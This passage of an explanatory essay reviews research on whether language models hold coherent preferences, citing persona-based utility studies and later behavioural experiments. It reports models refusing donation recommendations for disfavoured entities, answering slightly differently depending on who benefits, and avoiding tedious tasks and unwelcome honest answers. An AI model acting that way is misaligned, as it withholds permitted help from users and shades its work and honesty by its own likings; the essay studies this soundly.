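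But the same method produces utilities for characters. Mazeika and colleagues told a model that it was a politician, such as Joe Biden, and calculated utilities from its answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. A model's coherent preferences may therefore belong to the role it is playing, and a different prompt could replace them.

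Consistency may also be a skill that a model can apply to almost any preferences. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have particular attitudes to risk, and its choices closely matched them. Its consistency is no evidence that it would have had those attitudes without the training.

Better evidence of values would come from behaviour outside the questionnaire. Slama, Souly and colleagues looked for it in five frontier models in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (February 2026). The models' preferences among various entities were highly consistent across two methods of measurement. All five gave donation advice that matched their preferences, and refused more often to recommend donations to entities they liked less. On a set of factual questions, two models were slightly more accurate when their work benefited an entity they preferred, one showed the opposite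 pattern, and two showed no significant difference. On complex tasks, the researchers found no effect of preference on performance.

In *AI Revealed Preferences* (August 2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues let 20 models choose tasks and then made the models carry them out. The models tended to avoid tedious work and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. This result, which came from choices that had consequences, supports Mazeika and colleagues' claim about scale. Wang and colleagues argue that the models' training objectives don't explain many of these preferences.

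Results like these are enough to say that language models have some preferences, if a preference is a disposition to choose, but not that those preferences are complete. The evidence is weaker if a preference must be part of a lasting ranking that guides behaviour in general, because the preferences that shaped the models' advice had no consistent effect on how well the models worked.
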